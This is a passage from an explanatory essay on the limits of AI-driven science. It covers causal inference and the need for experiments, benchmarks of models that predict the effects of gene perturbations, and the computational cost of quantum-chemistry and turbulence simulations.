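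One virus protein unexpectedly forms a vault with 96 copies of the protein, whereas a mammalian vault has 78. The virus protein's vault encloses about 25% more space than a human one. The team learned this by imaging the particles with an electron microscope. Claude built a structural model from the images in 34 hours, a job that usually takes weeks.

Outside biologists valued the experiments more than the search. Edward Marcotte of the University of Texas told *Science* that earlier work had already pointed to vault proteins in bacteria, and that the real advance was showing that the particles form (Qubit, *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét*, 2026). Yuzhen Ye of Indiana University thought the work relied at least as much on conventional biology as on AI. Some of Claude's suggestions led to useless experiments. Independent experts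 have not yet reviewed the preprint.

The size of such a database is a poor guide to how much remains to be found in it. If a typical protein is a chain of 300 amino acids, each one of 20 kinds, then 15 billion proteins contain at most about 20 trillion bits of information. Much of that is repetition, because related proteins have similar sequences. titotal makes the same point with the example of a 400-megapixel camera, which records almost nothing useful in a dark room with its lens cap on.

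Even 20 trillion bits may be too few, or of the wrong kind, to answer a particular question. The search has not revealed what vaults are for, and a better reasoner might or might not work it out from the same sequences. Athukoralage and colleagues suggest studying the bacterial versions, because biologists have discovered the functions of other human proteins by experimenting on their bacterial relatives.

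## Why finding causes needs experiments

Medical records may show that people with high blood levels of some protein age faster, but not whether lowering the protein would help them. The protein might speed up ageing, ageing might raise the protein, or something else might do both. All three explanations can predict exactly the same records, so even a cleverer reader often couldn't tell which is right. To find out, researchers usually have to change the protein level and measure the effect on ageing.

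The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels: seeing, doing, and imagining what would have happened otherwise. The table applies these levels to two genes, X and Y, each of which is either on or off in a given cell.

| Level | A question on this level | What answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Among cells in which X is on, how often is Y on? | Observational data |
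| Doing | If someone switched X on, how often would Y be on? | An experiment |
| Imagining otherwise | Both genes are on in this cell. Would Y have been off if X had been off? | Usually neither, without further assumptions |

Pearl writes the answer to the question about seeing as P(Y=1 | X=1) and the answer to the question about doing as P(Y=1 | do(X=1)). *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (2024) explains that "do" stands for an intervention, such as a randomised trial. Answers on a higher level determine those on the levels below. For example, *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes observing as an experiment in which the researcher changes nothing. It is harder to get answers on a higher level from those on a lower one.

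### Two genes that usually agree

Suppose biologists record X and Y in so many cells that chance plays no part in the results. Each gene is on in half the cells, and the two agree in 80% of them. So both are on in 40% of cells, both are off in 40%, only X is on in 10% and only Y is on in 10%. At least three explanations fit these numbers exactly:

- X causes Y. X is on in a random half of the cells, and Y copies it 80% of the time.
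- Y causes X. Y is on in a random half of the cells, and X copies it 80% of the time.
- A hidden gene Z causes both. Z is on in half the cells, X copies it 90% of the time and Y, independently, 87.5% of the time. X and Y then agree in 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.8 of the cells.

An experimenter can tell them apart by switching on one gene in every cell and looking at the other.

| Explanation | Cells with Y on after switching X on | Cells with X on after switching Y on |
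|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 80% | 50% |
| Y causes X | 50% | 80% |
| Z causes both | 50% | 50% |

X might also affect Y a little while Z affects both. The records do limit what could happen if X were switched on in every cell. Nothing would change in the half of the cells where X is already on, which include the 40% of all cells in which both genes are on. For the other half, the records don't show what Y would do with X on, so Y might be on in all of those cells or in none. Y would therefore be on in between 40% and 90% of all cells. By the same argument, switching X off everywhere would leave Y on in between 10% and 60%.

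Having X on rather than off could therefore make Y up to 80 percentage points more common or up to 20 points less common. The records don't show even the direction of the effect, and recording more cells wouldn't help. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely, under stated assumptions. Here the effect of X on Y is not identifiable from observation alone.

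An experiment can leave questions open too. Suppose it finds gene Y on in 80% of cells when gene X is on and in 20% when X is off. Y might follow X in 80% of cells and do the opposite in the rest. Or Y might follow X in 60% of cells, always be on in 20%, and always be off in 20%. Both would give the same results, but they have different implications for whether Y would have been off without X in a cell where both genes are on. In the first case, Y would certainly have been off. In the second, the chance is 60 in 80, or 75%. Nobody can observe one cell with X both on and off at the same moment, just as nobody can observe one patient both with and without a drug to see whether it saved them.

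### The causal hierarchy theorem

Most systems behave like these genes. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues showed this in 2022 with a result that *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) calls the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. Without added assumptions, data from one level are almost never enough to answer every question on the next level. "Almost never" has an exact meaning here. Systems in which observation is enough to answer every question about interventions do exist, but if someone chose the strengths of all the causal links in a system at random, the probability of getting one would be zero.

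The theorem is about what the data determine, so it applies to any reasoner. Collecting more data of the same kind can overcome the limit on how much information a data set contains, but it can't overcome the limit in the theorem.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that AI scientists couldn't avoid laboratories by mining old observational records, because records of what happened under past conditions can't reliably predict what will happen under new ones. They still propose that AI use the records to discard weak hypotheses before anyone pays to test them.

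Scientists can sometimes find causes without new experiments, though the general rule that they need them seems right. The theorem allows for added assumptions, and scientists often have good ones. If Y always changes before X does, X can't be the cause. Astronomers know what makes planets move without having experimented on them, partly because they trust physics that people have tested on Earth. Old records also include the results of a great many experiments, which show what happens when people intervene, so a machine that reads them could still find causes that nobody has noticed.

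### How many experiments it takes

Good design can greatly reduce the number of experiments needed. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) gives the number it takes to find all the causal links among N variables. In each experiment, the researcher sets some of the variables independently at random and observes the others. A randomised variable no longer responds to its usual causes, so if another variable still varies with it, the randomised one must be having an effect.

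In the worst case, researchers need N − 1 experiments to find the causal relationships among N variables if they can randomise only one variable at a time, but only about log₂(N) + 1 if they can randomise any number at once.

Eight variables, for example, can be numbered in binary from 000 to 111. In the first round, researchers randomise every variable whose first digit is 1. They do the same for the second digit in the second round and the third digit in the third. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so at least one round randomises one of them and leaves the other free. If the free one doesn't respond, it might still affect the randomised one, or there might be no link. The researchers settle this with a fourth and final round, in which they change nothing and check whether the two are correlated. Randomising one variable at a time would take seven rounds.

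Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes. Testing them one at a time would take 19,999 experiments, while the best design needs 15. But most of those 15 would randomise about 10,000 genes at once, which few cells would be likely to survive. Randomising at most 16 genes at a time would take 3,749 experiments.

These figures depend on several assumptions:

- No hidden factor affects two or more of the variables.
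- There is no feedback, so no variable affects itself through a chain of others.
- The researchers have unlimited samples, so chance never misleads them.
- The way they picked the samples doesn't create false links.

Gene networks break at least one of these rules because they contain many feedback loops. For systems with hidden factors, Eberhardt and colleagues conjectured that N experiments would always be enough if each changed one variable, or 2 log₂(N) if each could change many at once. For 20,000 genes, that would be 20,000 experiments or about 29. Reliable prior knowledge can reduce these numbers, for example by ruling out links between certain genes.

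Doing more of these experiments doesn't have to take proportionally longer, because researchers can plan them all in advance and run them side by side, given enough equipment. Biologists do something close to this with a method called Perturb-seq. They use CRISPR to alter the activity of chosen genes in a large population of cells, usually one gene per cell, and then measure which genes are active in each cell. In March 2026, the drug-discovery company Xaira Therapeutics announced a data set of this kind that covers the whole genome, with 25.6 million altered cells in seven cellular settings.

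Running 20,000 single-gene tests in one kind of cell is now feasible, but testing every combination of genes in every kind of cell is not. The body has hundreds of kinds of cell, and a gene can behave differently in each. Some effects appear only when two genes change together, and 20,000 genes form about 200 million pairs.

### Ways around an experiment

Researchers have several methods for inferring causes from observational data. Each replaces the experiment with an assumption.

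The simplest method is to measure the other causes and adjust for them. If the biologists had recorded gene Z, they could have compared only cells in which Z was in the same state. If Z causes both X and Y, then Y is on in 87.5% of the cells with Z on and 12.5% of those with Z off, whether or not X is on. The average is 50%, which is what the experiment would find. This method works only if the researchers have measured every important common cause, and they can't determine from the data whether they have.

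Sometimes a rough idea of the hidden cause is enough to establish causation without an experiment. In the 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher, who had pioneered randomised experiments, suggested that a gene might both make people smoke and give them lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and in 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied that a hidden factor could explain all of that only if it were at least nine times as common among smokers. Nobody had a plausible candidate, and scientists accepted that smoking causes cancer without a trial that assigned people to smoke.

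An instrumental variable is something that changes X, can affect Y only through X, and shares no causes with Y. One example is a lottery that gives some people a discount on a medicine. The winners and losers are alike on average, so if the winners take more of the medicine and recover more often, the medicine probably works. The lottery isn't a valid instrument if winning helps people recover in some other way, such as by leaving them more money for food.

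Mendelian randomisation uses genetic variants as the instrument, because which variants a parent passes on is largely random. Suppose people with some variant have cholesterol half a unit higher than others and a heart attack risk one percentage point higher. If the variant affects this risk only through cholesterol, and the effect is proportional to the rise in cholesterol, each extra unit of cholesterol adds two percentage points of risk.

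The method has sometimes correctly predicted the results of trials. People with more HDL, the "good" cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks, but variants that mainly raise HDL don't seem to protect their carriers. Drugs that raise HDL have also mostly failed to prevent heart attacks. But many variants do several things at once, which breaks the assumption. Researchers can partly check for this by comparing variants. If two variants imply different effects of cholesterol, at least one is unreliable. For many questions, there's no suitable variant. A variant also acts from birth, so it may poorly predict the effect of a drug taken at 60.

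Another group of methods infers the direction of causation from the shape of the random noise. Let X be the roll of one die, and let Y be X plus the roll of another. Whatever X is, Y minus X is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 6. But the possible values of X depend on Y. If Y is 7, X could be any number from 1 to 6, while if Y is 12, X must be 6. Someone who thought Y caused X would have to explain why the randomness in X disappears when Y is 2 or 12.

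These methods typically assume straight-line relationships, no hidden common causes and no feedback. The noise also can't follow a bell curve, because then the data fit both causal directions equally well. The methods couldn't help with genes X and Y, since swapping the two names leaves the observed percentages unchanged.

A better reasoner could use these methods far more widely than people do and might find natural experiments that nobody has noticed, which could save a lot of laboratory work. It would still need reasons to believe each method's assumptions, and those reasons often come from earlier experiments.

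### Predicting interventions that nobody has tried

AI could also reduce the number of experiments needed by using the results of some interventions to predict the results of others. Gene perturbation (deliberately changing a gene's activity) is a good test of this because researchers can check thousands of predictions against measurements.

The specialised models did badly when Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven of them in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. Five were foundation models, which had first learned general patterns from large collections of cells. The data came from an experiment that increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in leukaemia cells. The models trained on the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted how increasing the activity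 of the other 62 pairs would affect other genes' activity.

All seven models had substantially larger errors than a rule that added up the separate effects of the two genes and used no data on pairs. The rule was hard to beat because only about 4% of the measured gene responses differed from the sum by more than chance would explain. A better model is needed to predict those exceptions, but none of the seven could find them better than a second rule that always predicted no change.

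They also tried to predict the effects of altering single genes that hadn't been altered in the training data. No deep-learning model consistently did better than simply predicting the average response to the genes that had been altered. The best method was a simple linear model trained on interventions in a different cell line. Training on unaltered cells gave little benefit. This fits the hierarchy theorem, though poor model design may also explain it. All four data sets came from cancer cells, so the results may not carry over to healthy tissue.

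In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (2025), Wong, Hill and Moccia of Pfizer found the same weakness with a different simple method. A later review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, describes the question as still open because foundation models do better on some newer measures.

### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, has held two public competitions on this problem. For the 2025 competition, it reduced the activity of 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells and measured about 300,000 cells. It gave teams the results for 150 of the genes as training data and reserved another 100 genes for the final test.

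Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that more than 300 teams made final submissions, and that the models improved at telling different interventions apart and at identifying the genes each one affects. But almost all of them did worse than a simple baseline on the average error across all genes. Some teams had focused on the other two measures because the scoring didn't penalise them for falling below the baseline on average error. The winners combined deep learning with ordinary statistics.

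The 2026 competition was harder because teams had to predict the effects of interventions in cell types for which they had data only on untreated cells. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that this is closer to what biologists need, because many rare or diseased cells are difficult to experiment on. Three cell lines were for practice and another three were for the final test. Teams could train on any data they could find.

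According to DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), researchers had already reduced the activity of 277 of the 300 test genes in one public data set, and 298 in data from two other cell lines. The leading teams adjusted these measured responses to the new cells. Even Xaira, which had advertised its model as accurately predicting experiments outside its training data, combined the model's output with real measurements and came third.

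The genome-sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.44, compared with 0.33 for the runners-up. The score combines six measures, so it isn't a percentage of correct predictions. Illumina had its own data on interventions in more than 200 cell lines. The runners-up were two independent researchers who had cleaned up and combined 222 data sets from 128 studies, so careful work on existing public data also helped a good deal.

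According to DeepTech's report on Arc's analysis, turning down a gene in the practice cells usually had a clear effect on 22 to 44 other genes, but Illumina's model typically predicted about 500. Illumina called its predictions "highly accurate". The ten best models also predicted responses that were too similar across different kinds of cell. Their predictions for the same gene in different cells had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, while the measured similarity was 0.55. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said the models don't yet add much to a real measurement in another cell line.

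### CellGemma

The strongest published result so far came shortly after the competition. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 1 December 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model trained on more than 564 million cell profiles and then on 15,905 interventions, including drugs, immune signals and changes to genes. The model predicts only how a particular response will differ from the average response, which simpler models had already captured.

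CellGemma was tested in 32 settings kept out of its training data, some with unfamiliar drugs and others with unfamiliar cells or genes. Repeated experiments never agree perfectly, so no model could match the measurements exactly. CellGemma recovered 49% of the signal achievable given this noise. Predicting the average response recovered 33%, and the best earlier model that could handle most of the settings recovered 31%.

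Wang and colleagues also used CellGemma to choose new experiments. Some immune therapies attack cancer cells that carry a protein called GPNMB, but certain thyroid tumours carry too little of it. They used the model to screen 15,000 compounds for any that might raise GPNMB levels. In laboratory tests, some compounds did, and some of those helped immune cells kill the tumour cells, though the effect varied between cell lines. The researchers call this a proof of concept. Both the benchmark and the laboratory results come from the team that built the model, and independent groups have yet to repeat them.

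It's hard to extrapolate from these results to a machine that outperforms scientists. These models mostly learn statistical patterns, whereas a better reasoner might work out what each protein does and why a liver cell responds differently from a neuron. CellGemma's lead over the average response suggests that existing data contained more information than earlier models had extracted. Nobody knows how much of the other 51% a reasoner could recover from the same data, or how much depends on unmeasured details of particular cells.

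The organisations building such models are paying for more experiments. In October 2026 the research organisation Biohub, two US government agencies and several partners announced $1.8 billion in funding, data and other resources for AI models of biology. Part of this will go towards measuring the responses of many more kinds of cell to interventions. Biohub's head of science, Alex Rives, hopes that accurate models will eventually let scientists "perform experiments digitally". Under this plan, the savings in laboratory work would come only after a very large round of new experiments.

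## What accurate simulation costs

Biologists have no equations for a whole cell, so they have to fit their models to measurements. Physicists have an equation for the electrons in ordinary molecules and materials, which Erwin Schrödinger published in 1926, but computers can solve it exactly only for very small systems. If they could solve it exactly for larger ones, calculations could replace a large part of experimental chemistry.

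### Twenty-eight electrons on a coarse grid

Electrons repel each other, so where one is likely to be depends on where all the others are. The solution of the equation, the wavefunction, therefore assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons.

Table salt has one sodium atom for every chlorine atom, and the two have 28 electrons between them. Suppose a physicist puts a coarse grid over this pair, with ten points along each of the three dimensions. One electron can be at any of 10³ = 1,000 points. Two electrons have 1,000² possible arrangements, and 28 have 1,000²⁸ = 10⁸⁴. Just storing the wavefunction would take 10⁸⁴ numbers, about 10,000 times the number of atoms in the observable universe.

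Electrons are identical, and swapping two of them changes only the sign of the wavefunction. This reduces the count by a factor of about 3 × 10²⁹, but more than 10⁵⁴ numbers remain. A grid of ten points is also far too coarse for accurate results.

Chemists mostly want a few quantities, such as the total energy of a molecule or the band gap of a material, rather than the full wavefunction. The band gap is a range of energies that no electron in the material can have. Its width helps determine the colour of an LED and how much sunlight a solar cell can absorb. Silicon's band gap is about 1.1 electronvolts (eV). Several methods calculate such quantities without the full wavefunction. They require less computation but are less accurate.

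### Cheaper methods and their errors

Density functional theory (DFT) replaces the wavefunction with the electron density, the average number of electrons around each point. On the salt grid, this takes 1,000 numbers instead of 10⁸⁴. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the density is enough, in principle, to determine the lowest energy the electrons can have.

The difficulty now lies in the universal functional. *Computational Complexity in Electronic Structure* (2012) describes it as a rule that takes any electron density and gives the lowest energy of motion and repulsion that electrons with that density could have. The rule is the same for every material, but nobody has a usable formula for it. Physicists can calculate most of it but must approximate the rest, which they call the exchange–correlation functional. The simplest approximation, the local density approximation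 (LDA), treats the electrons near each point as part of a uniform gas.

The GW method starts from a DFT result and calculates the energy needed to add or remove one electron, accounting for how the other electrons shift in response. Coupled cluster theory approximates the wavefunction itself by adding corrections for electrons that avoid each other in pairs, threes and so on. Its most popular version, CCSD(T), is usually accurate to about 1 kcal/mol for small, ordinary molecules, which chemists call chemical accuracy. At room temperature, an error of 1 kcal/mol in a reaction's energy barrier makes the predicted reaction speed wrong by a factor of about five.

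The work increases with the number of electrons, N, at very different rates.

| Method | How the work grows | What 1,000 times more computing allows |
|---|---|---|
| DFT with a simple functional | N³ | 10 times as many electrons |
| Standard GW | N⁴ | 5.6 times as many |
| Standard CCSD(T) | N⁷ | 2.7 times as many |
| Exact wavefunction on the ten-point grid | 1,000ᴺ | One more electron |

*Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory* (Großmann, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) compares band gaps calculated with four kinds of GW and two of the best DFT functionals. It starts from 472 materials with measured gaps. The table gives the average size of the error for the 94 materials that every method could handle.

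| Method | Average error (eV) |
|---|---|
| DFT with HSE06, a popular functional | 0.82 |
| DFT with mBJ, a functional designed for band gaps | 0.58 |
| Basic GW, from two different starting points | 0.46 and 0.57 |
| GW with a fuller treatment of how the other electrons respond | 0.31 |
| GW repeated until its input and output agree | 0.60 |
| The same, with a further correction to the electrons' response | 0.30 |

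A more rigorous calculation isn't always more accurate. Repeating GW until the results stop changing removes the dependence on the DFT starting point, but the resulting band gaps are about 15% too large. The less rigorous version is presumably more accurate because some of its errors cancel out. Only the further correction, which takes a great deal of computation, removes the overestimate.

Even the best of these methods is far from 1% accuracy, since an error of 0.30 eV is more than a quarter of silicon's band gap. But some of the disagreement comes from the measurements, and Großmann and colleagues consider their best method accurate enough to identify doubtful experimental values.

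The amount of computing required also limited the comparison. The calculations took several million processor-hours in total, and some needed hundreds of gigabytes of memory. The team had to leave out materials with more than 12 atoms in their repeating unit, or more than six for the more demanding methods. The best method produced a result for only 101 of the 171 materials whose repeating units were small enough.

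### From one minute to 19,000 years

Materials scientists often want to study much larger systems, such as a crystal with a defect or the boundary between two materials. Suppose that a computer with 128 processors takes one minute to simulate 100 electrons with DFT, and 100 minutes with GW. The rates of growth in the first table then give these times:

| Electrons | DFT | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
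| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

Going from 100 to 10,000 electrons multiplies N by 100. The work for DFT grows by a factor of 100³, which turns one minute into a million minutes, or 1.9 years. The work for GW grows by a factor of 100⁴, which turns 100 minutes into ten billion, or about 19,000 years. Polynomial growth can therefore put a calculation out of reach, even though it is slow by the standards of P versus NP.

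The 19,000-year figure applies only to the standard GW method. *Low-scaling GW calculations of quasi-particle energies for extended systems* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a version whose computation grows substantially more slowly than N⁴. It was already faster than the standard version for systems of fewer than 100 atoms. Other researchers have replaced parts of the calculation with averages over random samples, and *StochasticGW-GPU* (2026) presents a program that does this for molecules of more than 10,000 atoms. It cites another GW calculation that covered 42,240 atoms on one of the world's fastest supercomputers. A related method for predicting how a material absorbs light can now handle thousands of atoms, according to *Optical absorption spectra from the GW-Bethe-Salpeter framework for thousands of atoms* (2026).

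People achieved most of these savings by devising better algorithms, and a better reasoner could presumably find more. But a faster GW calculation would still have the errors in the table above. To reach 1% error, someone would have to find a better approximation that is also practical to compute.

### What the hardness proofs leave open

Schuch and Verstraete (2007), in *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory*, gave strong evidence that no fast and general formula for the universal functional exists, so even a very clever AI probably couldn't find one. Their proof uses a class of problems called QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP. A quantum computer can quickly check a proposed solution to a problem in QMA, but it probably can't always find one quickly.

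Schuch and Verstraete started with one of the hardest problems in QMA. In several steps, they translated it into the Hubbard model, a simplified material in which electrons hop around a square grid and repel each other when two are at the same point. They encoded the original problem in magnetic fields, a separate one at each grid point, so that the energy of the model's ground state, its lowest-energy state, gives the answer. Given a fast formula for the universal functional, DFT could find that energy quickly on an ordinary computer. The same formula would therefore let an ordinary computer solve every problem in QMA quickly, which hardly anyone believes is possible.

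The proof reveals little about real materials, which don't have a custom magnetic field at every atom. *The computational complexity of density functional theory* (2013) notes that nobody had yet proved a similar result using only electric forces. Bryan O'Gorman and colleagues did so in 2022, but only for electrons restricted to a fixed set of orbitals specified as part of the problem. The 2007 proof also assumes that the permitted error shrinks as the system grows. Schuch and Verstraete acknowledge that much lower accuracy is usually enough and that DFT works well in practice.

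These are also worst-case results, and they don't show how close any useful material comes to the worst case. Many materials may be far from it. If a crystal reliably settles into its ground state when it cools, a quantum computer could probably find that state by imitating the cooling. Glasses may never reach their ground states, but in that case nobody would measure those states.

The proofs make it very unlikely that one fast formula works for every conceivable system, but they don't rule out good formulas for the materials people want to make. Nobody knows how accurate such formulas could be.

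### Turbulence

Simulations that involve no quantum mechanics can require just as much computation. The Navier–Stokes equations describe most everyday flows of air and water very well. But a turbulent flow contains swirls of many sizes, and a full simulation has to track even the smallest.

The computation needed to simulate a flow accurately depends on the Reynolds number, Re, which is the speed of the flow times its size, divided by the fluid's viscosity. Larger and faster flows have higher Reynolds numbers and a wider range of swirls. According to a theory that Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1941, the largest swirls are about Re^(3/4) times as wide as the smallest. A grid that captures both needs about Re^(3/4) points in each of the three dimensions, or Re^(9/4) points in total. The time steps have to shrink along with the grid spacing, so their number also grows like Re^(3/4). The total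 work therefore grows like Re^(9/4) × Re^(3/4) = Re³.

For water flowing at 20 centimetres per second through a pipe 5 centimetres wide, Re is about 10,000. The simulation needs roughly a billion grid points and 1,000 time steps for the largest swirls to turn over once, which a supercomputer can easily manage. For the wing of an airliner at cruising speed, Re is about 30 million, or 3,000 times as high. The work is then 27 billion times as great. Storing the speed and pressure at each of the 7 × 10¹⁶ grid points would take about two billion gigabytes, hundreds of times the memory of the largest supercomputers in 2025. (These are rough estimates, because the formulas leave out constant factors.)

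A thousand times more computing power would raise the highest Reynolds number that engineers can fully simulate only tenfold. They therefore simulate only the larger swirls, or only the average flow, and use formulas to approximate the effect of what they leave out. They fit these formulas to experiments and to full simulations of simpler flows. The formulas are less reliable for unfamiliar flows, such as air breaking away from a wing that is about to stall.

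A wind tunnel produces turbulent flow with every swirl included, without needing a formula for it. Once somebody has built the tunnel and a model of the wing, an engineer can measure the drag within seconds. Better reasoning would help engineers choose which wings to test, but for some questions the experiment may remain cheaper than an equally accurate simulation.

### Surrogate models

Surrogate models can reduce this computation, because each new prediction takes little compute after training. The quality of the predictions depends heavily on where the training examples came from.

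Simulating how a protein folds would mean following thousands of atoms in steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second. Many proteins take a thousandth of a second or longer to fold, which would require at least a trillion steps. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the final shape without simulating the folding. Its training data came mostly from laboratories, including about 170,000 protein structures from a public archive that experimenters had been filling since 1971. In a blind test in 2020, its typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was about one ten-billionth of a metre, less than the width of an atom. The next best method's error was nearly three times as large.

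AlphaFold shows that a calculation that looks hopeless can still have a shortcut. The shortcut may work partly because natural proteins evolved to fold reliably, which probably makes them easier to predict than arbitrary chains of amino acids. AlphaFold also compares each protein with related ones from other species. It does less well on proteins with few known relatives, on parts of proteins that have no fixed shape, and on the effects of small mutations.

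Learned interatomic potentials are trained on the results of other simulations. A potential calculates the forces on a group of atoms from their positions, so that a computer can simulate their motion. Density functional theory (DFT) can also supply these forces, but it is too slow for many atoms over many steps. A network trained on DFT results can calculate the forces thousands of times faster, and the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the number of atoms. In 2025 Meta and its partners released a training set of more than 100 million DFT calculations on molecules, which had taken about six billion processor-hours. Good potentials match the DFT energies to within a few thousandths to a few hundredths of an electronvolt per atom.

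But a potential that imitated DFT perfectly would still have DFT's errors (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*). In practice, a potential can also fail on arrangements of atoms unlike those in its training data. One trained only on intact molecules, for example, may give nonsensical results when a bond breaks.

### Skala, a learned functional

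Luise and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, tried to improve DFT itself. Their model, Skala, is a small neural network that replaces the exchange–correlation functional. Experiments couldn't provide enough training data, so the team used about 400,000 energy differences, most of which they calculated with wavefunction methods about as accurate as CCSD(T). These methods require so much computation that they are practical only for small molecules, but DFT with Skala can handle larger ones.

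On a standard collection of 55 chemistry tests, the current version of Skala has a weighted average error of 2.8 kcal/mol, compared with 3.2 for the best conventional functional in the comparison. Skala was the most accurate on 32 of the tests. The conventional functionals closest to it in accuracy are hybrids, which add part of a more computationally demanding calculation. Hybrids took three to six times as long as Skala for the part of the work that depends on the functional.

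Skala still isn't accurate enough to replace many experiments. On a set of 76 reaction barriers, its average error was 1.75 kcal/mol, and three of the hybrids did better. At room temperature, an error of that size makes the predicted reaction rate wrong by a factor of about 19.

A second test, on the energy needed to break small molecules into separate atoms, shows how much the training data matter. For 183 of the 200 molecules, a single arrangement of electrons in orbitals is a good first approximation, as it was for all the molecules of this kind in the training data. Skala's average error on these 183 was 0.92 kcal/mol, within chemical accuracy. Its average for all 200 was 1.23 kcal/mol, so its error on the other 17 must have averaged about 4.6 kcal/mol, five times as much.

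Those 17 are mild cases of strong correlation, in which several arrangements of electrons matter at once. Strong correlation is common in compounds of metals such as iron and copper, including many catalysts and high-temperature superconductors. Luise and colleagues say that producing large amounts of accurate training data for such systems will require scientific and computational advances.

Skala's training data included only molecules and atoms, but in September 2026 Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues tested it on solids in *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K*. Its average band-gap error for 15 materials was 0.43 eV, compared with 1.41 eV for LDA and 0.44 eV for a hybrid functional. For boron arsenide, one of the 15, experiments have given band gaps of both 1.46 and 1.82 eV. Using the higher value instead of the lower gives the hybrid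 a lower average error than Skala, so uncertainty in the measurements can hide small differences between methods.

Skala was less successful at predicting the spacing of atoms in solids. In another test, it underestimated the spacing in all ten crystals, by between 0.7% and 3.1%. Pototschnig and colleagues suspect that the lack of solids in the training data is part of the reason, along with other approximations in the calculation. They suggest retraining Skala on accurate calculations for solids, but these calculations require a great deal of computation.

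Numerical settings can matter as much as the functional. Skala's average error in the binding energy of 13 kinds of ice fell from 21 kJ/mol to 1.2 kJ/mol with a larger set of mathematical functions for describing the electrons. To run simulations well, an AI would have to catch such problems, which mostly takes careful checking and more computing.

Luise and colleagues hope to extend the accuracy achievable for small systems to large ones. Computationally demanding calculations on small molecules would provide data to train a functional, DFT with that functional would produce data for larger molecules, and those data would train fast potentials. The computing time for the initial calculations would then be spread over a huge number of fast predictions. But errors can also carry over from one step to the next, and someone would have to compare the final predictions with experiments to find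 out how large the errors had become.

### Quantum computers

A quantum computer could store the wavefunction much more compactly. Ten quantum bits, or qubits, can represent an electron spread over 1,000 grid points, so 280 qubits can represent the 28 electrons in the salt example. The user can't read out all 10⁸⁴ numbers, but can measure particular quantities such as the energy.

Physical qubits are error-prone, so each reliable qubit has to be built from many of them. In 2021 Joonho Lee and colleagues estimated the resources needed to calculate the energy of FeMoco, a strongly correlated cluster of atoms that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Their estimate was about four million physical qubits running for just under four days. Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, has 105. The largest machines announced by the end of 2025 were thousands of times too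 small, although better algorithms have been lowering the requirements.

It is also unclear how many problems in chemistry need a quantum computer. The calculation works well only if it starts from a reasonable guess at the ground state, and when a good guess is easy to find, an ordinary computer may be able to solve the problem too. In 2023 Seunghoon Lee, Garnet Chan and colleagues found no evidence that quantum computers would have an exponential advantage in calculating ground states across chemistry in general. A smaller advantage could still be valuable, for example if it let quantum computers supply the training data on strongly correlated systems that Skala lacks.

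### When a simulation can replace an experiment

A simulation can replace an experiment if scientists know the equations and the values to put into them, can solve the equations accurately enough, and have tested the method on similar cases. Engineers rely on such simulations every day, for instance to calculate the stresses in an ordinary steel beam.

Even a perfect method can fail when its inputs are unknown. Replacing one silicon atom in ten million with phosphorus makes silicon conduct electricity several hundred thousand times better. So an exact solution of Schrödinger's equation for pure silicon could not predict the conductivity of a particular piece unless someone had measured its impurities. The problem is much worse for a living cell, which contains thousands of substances in unknown amounts.

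Testing matters because a method can be accurate in one area and wrong in another. Skala, for example, was accurate for molecules but wrong for the spacing of atoms in solids. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, and its laboratories have since relied heavily on simulations to check that the warheads still work. They can do this partly because they have records of more than 1,000 earlier tests, and they still run smaller experiments. They would have less reason to trust the same programs for a radically new design.

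Duraisamy (2025), in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, argues that AI systems will always need experiments because simulators are imperfect and add their own biases. He also thinks Gödel's theorems and Wolfram's computational irreducibility guarantee this. The argument from imperfect simulators is stronger, since Gödel's theorems are about what can be proved from a set of axioms, not whether a simulation matches a measurement. How strong it is depends on the field, because simulators will probably get much better where the equations are known and improve more slowly where they are not.

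Even when a simulation can't replace experiments, it can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 candidate materials would work, and that a simulation correctly passes 90 of them but wrongly passes 5% of the rest. The laboratory then has to test 585 materials instead of 10,000. If a better method cuts the wrong passes to 1%, the number falls to 189. Luise and colleagues say that current screening programmes often send too many candidates to the laboratory, where a large share fail. More accurate simulation could greatly reduce this waste, but chemists would still have to make and measure the materials that pass.

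## Chaotic systems and the limits of prediction

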